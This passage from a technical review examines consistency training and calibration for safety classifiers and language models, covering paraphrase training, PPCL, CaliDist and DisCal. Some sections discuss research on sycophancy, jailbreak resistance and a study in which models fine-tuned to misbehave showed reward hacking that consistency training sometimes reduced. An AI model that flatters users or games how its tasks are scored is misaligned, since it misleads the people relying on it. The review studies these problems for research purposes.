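Pinneri and Louizos report an effect in the other direction, from calibration to agreement. They say temperature scaling reduced ShieldGemma's flip rate from about 50% to 3% for replies with scores between 25% and 75%. But temperature scaling never changes a model's answers, so it can't remove any flips. Pinneri and Louizos prove this in an appendix, and the flip rates on either side of the 50% threshold are identical before and after scaling.

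The flip rate in the middle group falls because scaling moves other replies into the group. At a temperature of 5, any original score between 0.4% and 99.6% ends up between 25% and 75%. If the group starts with 100 replies, of which 50 flip, and scaling adds 1,550 that never flip, the rate drops from 50% to 3% even though the same 50 replies still flip.

For the two Granite models, the flip rate in the middle group rose after scaling, from 49% to 64% in one and from 24% to 37% in the other, again without any change in the answers. These changes are surprisingly large for temperatures close to 1, and are a good reason not to rely on rates within these groups. The main figures for paraphrase training use the same groups, and that training also lowered confidence, so part of its apparent benefit may come from the regrouping too.

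Splitting the replies at 50% gives a cleaner comparison. When the original reply scored as unsafe, paraphrase training lowered the flip rate for all six models, for example from 79% to 37% for the smaller LLaMA Guard. When the original scored as safe, the flip rate rose for five of the six, for example from 0.8% to 3.6% for the smaller ShieldGemma. This trade-off could suit a safety filter, because a flip from unsafe to safe lets harmful text through, but it is not a general gain in consistency. Training can also change which replies fall on each side of the threshold.

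Results on unfamiliar styles were mixed as well. Pinneri and Louizos reworded replies as Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk, styles they had not used in training. Of 18 flip rates (three score groups for each of six models), 14 fell and four rose. For replies that the larger Granite model scored as confidently safe, the flip rate rose from 19% to 27%.

Some of the paraphrases may have changed the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos checked Qwen's judgements against human similarity ratings for 1,379 sentence pairs. At the threshold they used, precision was 64%, so more than a third of the pairs Qwen accepted were not equivalent by the human ratings. They also describe its precision as over 90%, but that requires a much stricter threshold, which finds fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs.

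Precision on the actual training paraphrases could be higher, because most rewordings by a language model probably keep the meaning, whereas only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. If 80% of the rewordings kept the meaning, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96%. But Qwen checked its own rewordings and may have missed some of its mistakes.

One published example treats "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as equivalent, although the second allows authorised visitors. The larger LLaMA Guard scored them 21% and 90% before training, and 12% and 44% after. Some of the original difference may have been justified, since the sentences differ in meaning.

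### Why image gains may not carry over to text

The calibration results for images and text differ partly because researchers measured them on different kinds of input. AugMix's largest calibration gains were on corrupted images. On clean text, EDA at best reduced ECE from 7.4% to 5.0%, which is about the same as AugMix's gain on clean CIFAR-10 images. The text experiments don't include ECE on typing errors, word edits or paraphrases, where the gains could be larger. Even so, there are reasons to expect agreement training to work less well on text.

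**Edits to text can easily change the correct label.** A model that gives the same prediction before and after such an edit becomes overconfident, as the earlier calculation showed. The imprecise paraphrase filter is evidence that label-changing edits are hard to screen out. These edits could also explain why Chen and colleagues sometimes saw harm from adding edited texts, and why Lowell and colleagues found that back-translation lowered F1 on clinical-trial reports. None of these researchers measured how often an edit changed the correct label, so it is unclear how much of the harm such changes explain.

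Edits to text are also hard to make milder. AugMix blends each altered image with the original, but blending two sentences word by word doesn't produce a readable sentence. Jukić and Šnajder avoid the problem by working with embeddings, which are continuous, but a small shift in an embedding doesn't correspond to any particular typing error.

**Text has no standard scale of corruption severity.** The nearest equivalent to ImageNet-C's five severities is the share of words or tokens changed. Jukić and Šnajder used 10%, 15% and 20%. With ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA-2's average score fell from 86.8 on clean text to 83.1, 81.3 and 78.6 at those levels.

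But changing the same percentage of words can do very different amounts of damage. In the datasets that Kim and colleagues used, changing 10% of the words affects about one word in a typical TREC question, two in an SST-2 sentence and 32 in a 20 Newsgroups article. The damage also depends on which words change, since losing "the" usually matters less than losing "not". An ECE averaged over texts with 10% of their words changed would therefore mix harmless edits with ones that make the original label wrong.

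**Pretrained models sometimes start out well calibrated**, which leaves less overconfidence for a penalty to correct. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), Desai and Durrett found that BERT and RoBERTa had an ECE between 1.2% and 4.7% on three tasks when the test text came from the same dataset as the training text.

Pretraining does not guarantee good calibration, though. On 15 topics from 20 Newsgroups, Kong and colleagues found an ECE of 9.5% for BERT and 4.0% for a small convolutional network without BERT's pretraining, although BERT was 3.5 points more accurate. The amount of labelled data may explain part of the disagreement with Desai and Durrett. One of the datasets they used has more than half a million training examples, while the 15-topic set has about 7,000. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, RoBERTa's ECE also fell on all three datasets when it was trained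 on ten times as much data.

RoBERTa's good calibration can disappear when the text changes. Desai and Durrett found that its ECE barely changed between two datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, at 1.2% and 1.4%. But when they trained it to recognise duplicate questions and tested it on paraphrased tweets, ECE rose from 3.1% to 9.6%. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal also found fine-tuned RoBERTa models poorly calibrated on text from other datasets. So even if a penalty does little on clean text, there could still be a lot of overconfidence for it to correct on unfamiliar text.

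## Generative language models: penalising disagreement or using it as a signal

A text classifier gives one set of probabilities per input, but a generative language model gives a new set for every token it writes. A divergence penalty can still compare the model's predictions after a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and which predictions it compares determines which kind of confidence the training affects. Instead of penalising disagreement, a program can use it as a signal, without retraining the model, by lowering the confidence assigned to answers that differ between the two prompts.

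### Where to apply the penalty

The most direct method feeds the model the same answer after both prompts, one token at a time, and compares the two predictions for each next token. For an answer y of n tokens,

penalty = (1/n) Σⱼ D(p(· | x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁), p(· | x′, y₁…yⱼ₋₁))

Here p(· | x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) is the model's probability distribution for token j after the clean prompt x and the first j − 1 answer tokens. Using the same answer tokens after both prompts keeps the two predictions comparable, but it enforces agreement only along that one answer. When generating an answer, the model continues from its own tokens, so a typing error in the prompt that changes the first answer token can lead to text the penalty never covered. With KL(clean‖corrupted), sampling the answers from the model after the clean prompt avoids this. The sum over positions then equals, on average, the KL between the two distributions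 over whole answers.

This penalty acts on next-token probabilities. If agreement is perfect, these probabilities are as well calibrated on corrupted prompts as on clean ones, but they don't directly give the chance that the whole answer is right. Averaging over positions also gives little weight to the tokens that matter, since a single word may decide whether a 200-word answer is correct. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) therefore examines which segments of the output become unstable, as well as whether two full outputs are similar.

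For a multiple-choice question, the penalty can be limited to the token that names the choice, such as A or B. The model then acts as a classifier, so the earlier transfer argument applies and ECE directly measures the effect on calibration. If the alteration reorders the options, the training code has to match the letters that name the same option before comparing the predictions.

A third option is to compare the confidence the model states in words, such as "80% sure". Agreement then keeps the stated number the same but does not constrain the token probabilities behind the answer, which can differ from that number. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), approving, critical and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the models' internal probabilities. Stated confidence also depends on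 how the prompt asks for it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives it an average robustness score of 0.99 when the request for an answer is reworded and 0.91 when the request for confidence is reworded, so training with a penalty on stated confidence should vary the wording of both requests.

### Agreement on tokens and agreement on meaning

Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and the model answers in two tokens, first "Not" or "Quite", then "safe" or "edible". "Not safe" and "Not edible" mean the same thing here. The table compares a clean prompt with two possible effects of typing errors, using "Not safe" as the answer fed to the model.

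| Prompt | "Not" | "safe" after "Not" | Exact answer "Not safe" | Either warning | JS, averaged over both positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 80% | 72% | 90% | – |
| Corrupted, wording changes | 90% | 20% | 18% | 90% | 0.096 |
| Corrupted, meaning changes | 60% | 80% | 48% | 60% | 0.032 |

In the second row, the model's confidence that the mushroom is unsafe is unchanged, and only its wording has switched from "safe" to "edible". In the third, its confidence in the warning has dropped by 30 points. Yet the penalty for the harmless change of wording is three times as large as the penalty for the drop in confidence. The probability of the exact answer is just as misleading, because it falls further in the second row than in the third.

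Perfect agreement on next-token probabilities after every possible prefix would guarantee agreement on meaning. When agreement is imperfect, a token-level penalty acts partly to keep the wording fixed. Penalising differences in meaning would require adding up the probabilities of equivalent answers, which for free text means sampling many answers and deciding which ones match.

### Prompt perturbation consistency learning

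Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, used a token penalty for voice assistants. Their method, PPCL, fine-tunes a model to write out the intent of a request, such as setting an alarm, and its details, or slots, such as the time. They altered requests by replacing up to three words with synonyms or sound-alikes, or by paraphrasing the whole request, and discarded copies that an automatic similarity score rated too different. The loss is

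loss = λ₁ · CE(clean) + λ₂ · CE(altered) + λ₃ · JS

where CE is the cross-entropy with the correct output and JS is averaged over output positions. Paraphrases can change the length of the output, so for these PPCL first averages the probabilities over all positions and then compares the two averages. This discards word order, so it can't detect two labels that have swapped places.

On MASSIVE, a set of assistant requests, altering the text lowered LLaMA-7B's performance by 13% on intents and 22% on slots. The next table shows how much of that loss each version of the training recovered, averaged over the three kinds of alteration.

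| Added to the label loss on clean requests | Intents | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| JS penalty | 9% | 15% |
| Label loss on altered requests | 46% | 49% |
| Both (PPCL) | 59% | 69% |
| Label loss on about ten times as many altered requests | 58% | 59% |

The second and third rows differ only in the penalty, a comparison that the DiGN experiment lacked. The penalty recovered another 13 points on intents and 20 on slots, although tuning the three weights for each dataset may have favoured PPCL. The penalty did little without labels on the altered requests. Qiang and colleagues measured accuracy and F1 but not calibration.

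One of their successful examples also shows how an alteration can change the correct label. They paraphrase "create an alarm for today at ten am" as "set a reminder for today at ten am" and count it as an error when the model chooses the calendar. After PPCL, the model sets an alarm, although many users who asked for a reminder would have wanted one.

A broader test was less favourable to PPCL. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets with several prompt templates for each, then tested them on 11 datasets from unseen kinds of task. PPCL beat training on a single template, but training on varied templates alone usually did as well or better. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was an exception, with PPCL achieving the best average accuracy and the best accuracy on the worst template. With every method, the gap between the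 best and worst templates was 40% to 57% of performance.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also measured the divergence itself. On the kinds of task used in training, varied templates alone cut it by a factor of two to five, and PPCL reduced it further by at most a factor of 1.19. On the unseen tasks, PPCL's advantage disappeared, and for the smallest Llama its divergence was the highest of all the multi-template methods. A larger weight doesn't seem to fix this. Raising λ₃ from 1 to 10 on the smallest Qwen model slightly improved results on the worst template but lowered the average, and at 100 performance collapsed. They scored the answers by accuracy and by overlap with reference texts, so the effect on calibration is unknown in this experiment too.

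### Consistency training against sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) treats it as disagreement between two prompts: a clean question, and the same question with a cue such as "I like answer A". The model first answers the clean question, and training then makes it give that answer y to the prompt with the cue. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss for one such prompt as

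loss = −ln p(y | x′)

This resembles UDA, with a response from the starting model as the fixed target. The formula contains no divergence, but sampling y from the starting model's unmodified probabilities makes the average loss equal to KL(clean‖corrupted) over whole answers, plus a constant. The sampling method therefore affects calibration. If the starting model gives A 70% and B 30% on the clean question, sampled targets train the model towards 70% for A on the version with the cue. Always using the most likely answer trains it towards 100%, as hard labels do in FixMatch.

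In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested BCT on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using prompts in which the user prefers a wrong answer. BCT made all five models more resistant to the user's suggestion without lowering their accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The accuracy of the two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models rose by about two standard errors.

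They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which penalises the squared difference between the model's internal activations on the two prompts, over the text shared at the end of both. The clean activations come from the starting model and stay fixed. In a preliminary test, they copied clean activations directly into a small Gemma model, which then resisted the suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Training with ACT reduced sycophancy about as much as BCT did. The sycophancy results cover resistance and accuracy but not calibration, although ECE would have been easy to compute from multiple-choice answers.

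Perfect agreement isn't always the right goal. If users who suggest an answer are usually right, the suggestion is evidence, and a calibrated model should move towards it. The training cues contained only wrong suggestions, so they didn't train the model to do this.

Training for agreement can also reinforce bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to misbehave in specific ways and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. Some methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in about 80% of runs. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to suppress behaviour that varies between prompts and strengthen behaviour that is already stable. It could strengthen overconfidence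 in the same way, as agreement alone does not correct it.

### Noise in the class scores

The opposite approach leaves the model unchanged and measures how easily its answers change. The image version of *Consistency Calibration* runs the full network on each altered copy, and the experiments used 100 copies. The default version needs much less compute because it runs the network only once. It then adds random noise to the logits 1,000 times and uses the share of noisy versions that favour a class as the confidence in that class. About 16 repetitions already work well. The method uses the noise strength that gives the lowest ECE on labelled validation images.

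| Network and test set | Uncalibrated ECE | Temperature scaling | Logit noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.5% | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 5.6% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

The other baselines were three variants of temperature scaling and a method that calibrates groups of similar inputs separately. The last method was slightly better on one vision transformer but took more computation. Logit noise also raised NLL, so it did not improve the probabilities by every measure.

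The default version computes confidence from the original logits alone, so it doesn't test whether an answer survives a change to the image. With two classes, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 3 turns a logit gap of 5 into 88% confidence and a gap of 10 into 99%. Temperature scaling at 2.5 gives 88% and 98%, so the two methods are nearly the same in that case. The advantage in the table probably comes from how they treat many classes. All of these results are for clean images.

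### CaliDist: answers under misleading hints

Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, test whether a language model keeps its answer when the prompt pushes it towards another:

1. The model answers the original question with confidence p.
2. For each label it did not choose, the program adds a distractor that favours that label. This can be an assertion ("Wikipedia claims that the answer is…"), a question ("Do you think the answer could be…?") or a misleading sentence inside the text itself.
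3. The program computes μ, the share of distracted answers that changed, weighted by their confidence, and δ, the difference between p and the average distracted confidence.
4. It combines these into a reliability score, r = (1 − μ)/(δ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant.
5. A fitted S-shaped curve turns r into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies p.

In one illustration, p is 90%, μ is 0.1 and the average distracted confidence is 40%, so δ is 0.5 and r is 1.8. The curve turns this into a factor of 0.45, which gives a final confidence of 41%. The answer never changes. Fitting the curve requires 200 labelled examples per task.

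Jawad and Caragea report that ECE fell from 23% to 7% on average. The experiments cover seven benchmarks and six models, but test the two proprietary models on only three benchmarks. The table gives average ECE when p comes from token probabilities and the distractors are assertions. Self-consistency samples 15 answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence.

| Model | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Self-consistency | CaliDist |
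|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 7.4% | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.3% | 24.1% | 26.1% | 3.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16.2% | 8.1% | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.1% | 32.4% | 34.3% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.6% | – | 19.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | – | 17.5% | 4.3% |

The gains were much smaller for stated confidence, where average ECE was still 6% to 15%. ECE hardly changed for the two proprietary models. Jawad and Caragea write that CaliDist improved stated confidence in every setting on the open models, but their figures include small increases in ECE, such as from 3.2% to 3.5% for Qwen3 on one benchmark.

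The formula for r may be part of the problem. If a model outputs 90% before and after every distractor, δ is zero and r is about 10 billion. The program then rescales r to run from 0 to 10, which leaves r close to zero for almost all other examples. This will often happen with a model that repeats round numbers.

Low ECE is also weak evidence that the distractors matter. On MSciNLI, a test of how two scientific sentences relate, Qwen3 was right about 61% of the time at nearly 100% confidence. Assigning 61% confidence to every answer would bring ECE close to zero and give a Brier score of 0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.237. CaliDist scored 0.226 to 0.234, so the distractors improved little on a uniform cut in confidence. They helped more on Yahoo questions, where a uniform cut would score 0.208 and CaliDist scored 0.185 to 0.196. The temperature-scaling results for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also look suspiciously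 poor, since a high enough temperature should have removed most of this overconfidence.

AUROC is a better test of the signal. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it is 50% for a useless signal and 100% for a perfect one. CaliDist raised Qwen3's AUROC from 64% to 68% on MSciNLI and from 61% to 71% on Yahoo questions. The distractors help identify wrong answers, but less than the fall in ECE suggests.

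### DisCal: repeated answers to a noisy question

In *DisCal*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on misspelled text, which the classifier studies did not. They changed one character in 30% of the words in maths problems and left the numbers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-7B's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 59.1%, and its ECE rose from 9.7% to 35.8% because its confidence did not fall enough to match, as in the blurred dog example.

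DisCal samples five answers to the misspelled problem and keeps the first. It computes the entropy of the five answers and the share that match the most common one. It combines these two values, using three fitted weights, into a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the first answer's token confidence by that factor. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights once, on misspelled GSM8K training problems, and used them for every model and test set. The table gives ECE for DeepSeek-7B with 30% of words misspelled.

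| Test set | Token confidence | Best other baseline | DisCal, unfitted weights | DisCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (easy) | 26.7% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K (medium) | 35.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| AIME (hard) | 47.2% | 25.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% |

The reported reduction of up to 39.21% is the difference between 47.2% and 8.0%, so it is in percentage points, relative to raw token confidence. The reduction against the best baseline on AIME is 17 points. The baselines also included token entropy, semantic entropy (which groups sampled answers by meaning), self-consistency and asking the model to critique its own answer. None of them was fitted to misspelled problems, which gave DisCal an advantage. The unfitted version of DisCal was worse than self-consistency on SVAMP. But AUROC on AIME rose from 69% with token confidence to 89%, so the signal itself is useful.

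DisCal's signal is disagreement between random samples from the same prompt. It never compares the misspelled problem with the clean one or with a second misspelling. The next table shows what each method varies and what it requires.

| Method | What varies | Extra model calls per input |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency Calibration, default | Noise in the logits | None |
| Consistency Calibration, image version | The image | 100 |
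| CaliDist | A misleading hint | One or two for each label not chosen |
| DisCal | Random sampling only | Four |

CaliDist needs nine extra calls for a ten-topic question, or 18 with the two assertions per label used in the main results. DisCal makes four calls, but these can take more compute because each one produces a full chain of reasoning. Both methods multiply confidence by at most 1, so they can't correct an underconfident model.

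### Can a model that always agrees still show doubt?

Agreement training removes the disagreement that these methods rely on. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and rewording the questions changes 4 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The original answers that changed were right 29% of the time and the others 88%, so a change is a reason to doubt the original answer. If training stops all the changes without correcting any answers, every answer looks equally reliable, at 80%.

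ECE would not measure this loss, because the confidences are perfectly calibrated both before training, at 29% and 88%, and afterwards, at 80% for every answer. The AUROC, however, falls from 72.5% to 50%, so someone who sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer could no longer use confidence to choose which ones to send.

BCT and CaliDist conflict most directly, because a hint that an expert favours answer B is a typical sycophancy cue. If BCT worked perfectly, μ and δ would be zero for every question. A curve fitted before BCT training would then leave confidence almost unchanged, and the original overconfidence would return. Refitting the curve could correct the average, but it could not restore the lost information about individual answers. R-Drop raises the same problem for Monte Carlo dropout.

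Sampled answers can still differ even when the model's probabilities agree across the two prompts. If the model gives one answer 60% and another 40% after both prompts, the divergence penalty is zero, but two random samples differ 48% of the time. DisCal's signal could therefore survive a penalty with soft targets. Hard targets are more damaging. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) take a majority vote over several wordings of a prompt and train the model to give the winning answer to all of them. If six wordings out of ten produce the same wrong answer, the training pushes the other four towards it and raises the model's confidence in it.

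Training might also make the remaining changes a better warning of error, if it corrects most of the answers that used to change or stabilises right answers more than wrong ones. Some evidence suggests that the signal can survive milder training. The network in the image version of *Consistency Calibration* was trained on random crops and flips without an agreement penalty, and its consistency across cropped and flipped copies still gave better calibration than its original confidence. PPCL's agreement did not carry over to new tasks, which suggests that disagreement would remain there and help detect errors, although the model would be less robust.

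To test directly whether agreement training hides a model's uncertainty, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same clean and altered prompts, with label loss on both. The first copy would have no disagreement penalty, the second a penalty with soft targets, and the third a penalty with hard targets. Researchers would then apply CaliDist and repeated sampling to each copy, refit the calibration curves, and compare accuracy, ECE and AUROC on the alterations used in training and on new ones. If agreement training hides uncertainty, AUROC should be lower in the penalised copies than in the unpenalised one, especially on the alterations used in training, even where ECE stays low.

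Neither Jawad and Caragea nor Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after agreement training, and the training studies measured only accuracy, text overlap or rates of misbehaviour. Jawad and Caragea leave open whether larger models might resist distractors too well for the method to work. They also suggest using the method's signals in training to make models more stable, but this could remove the disagreement that the method relies on. Anyone who wants both a more stable model and a useful disagreement signal should probably keep at least one kind of alteration out of training and use it only to measure disagreement.
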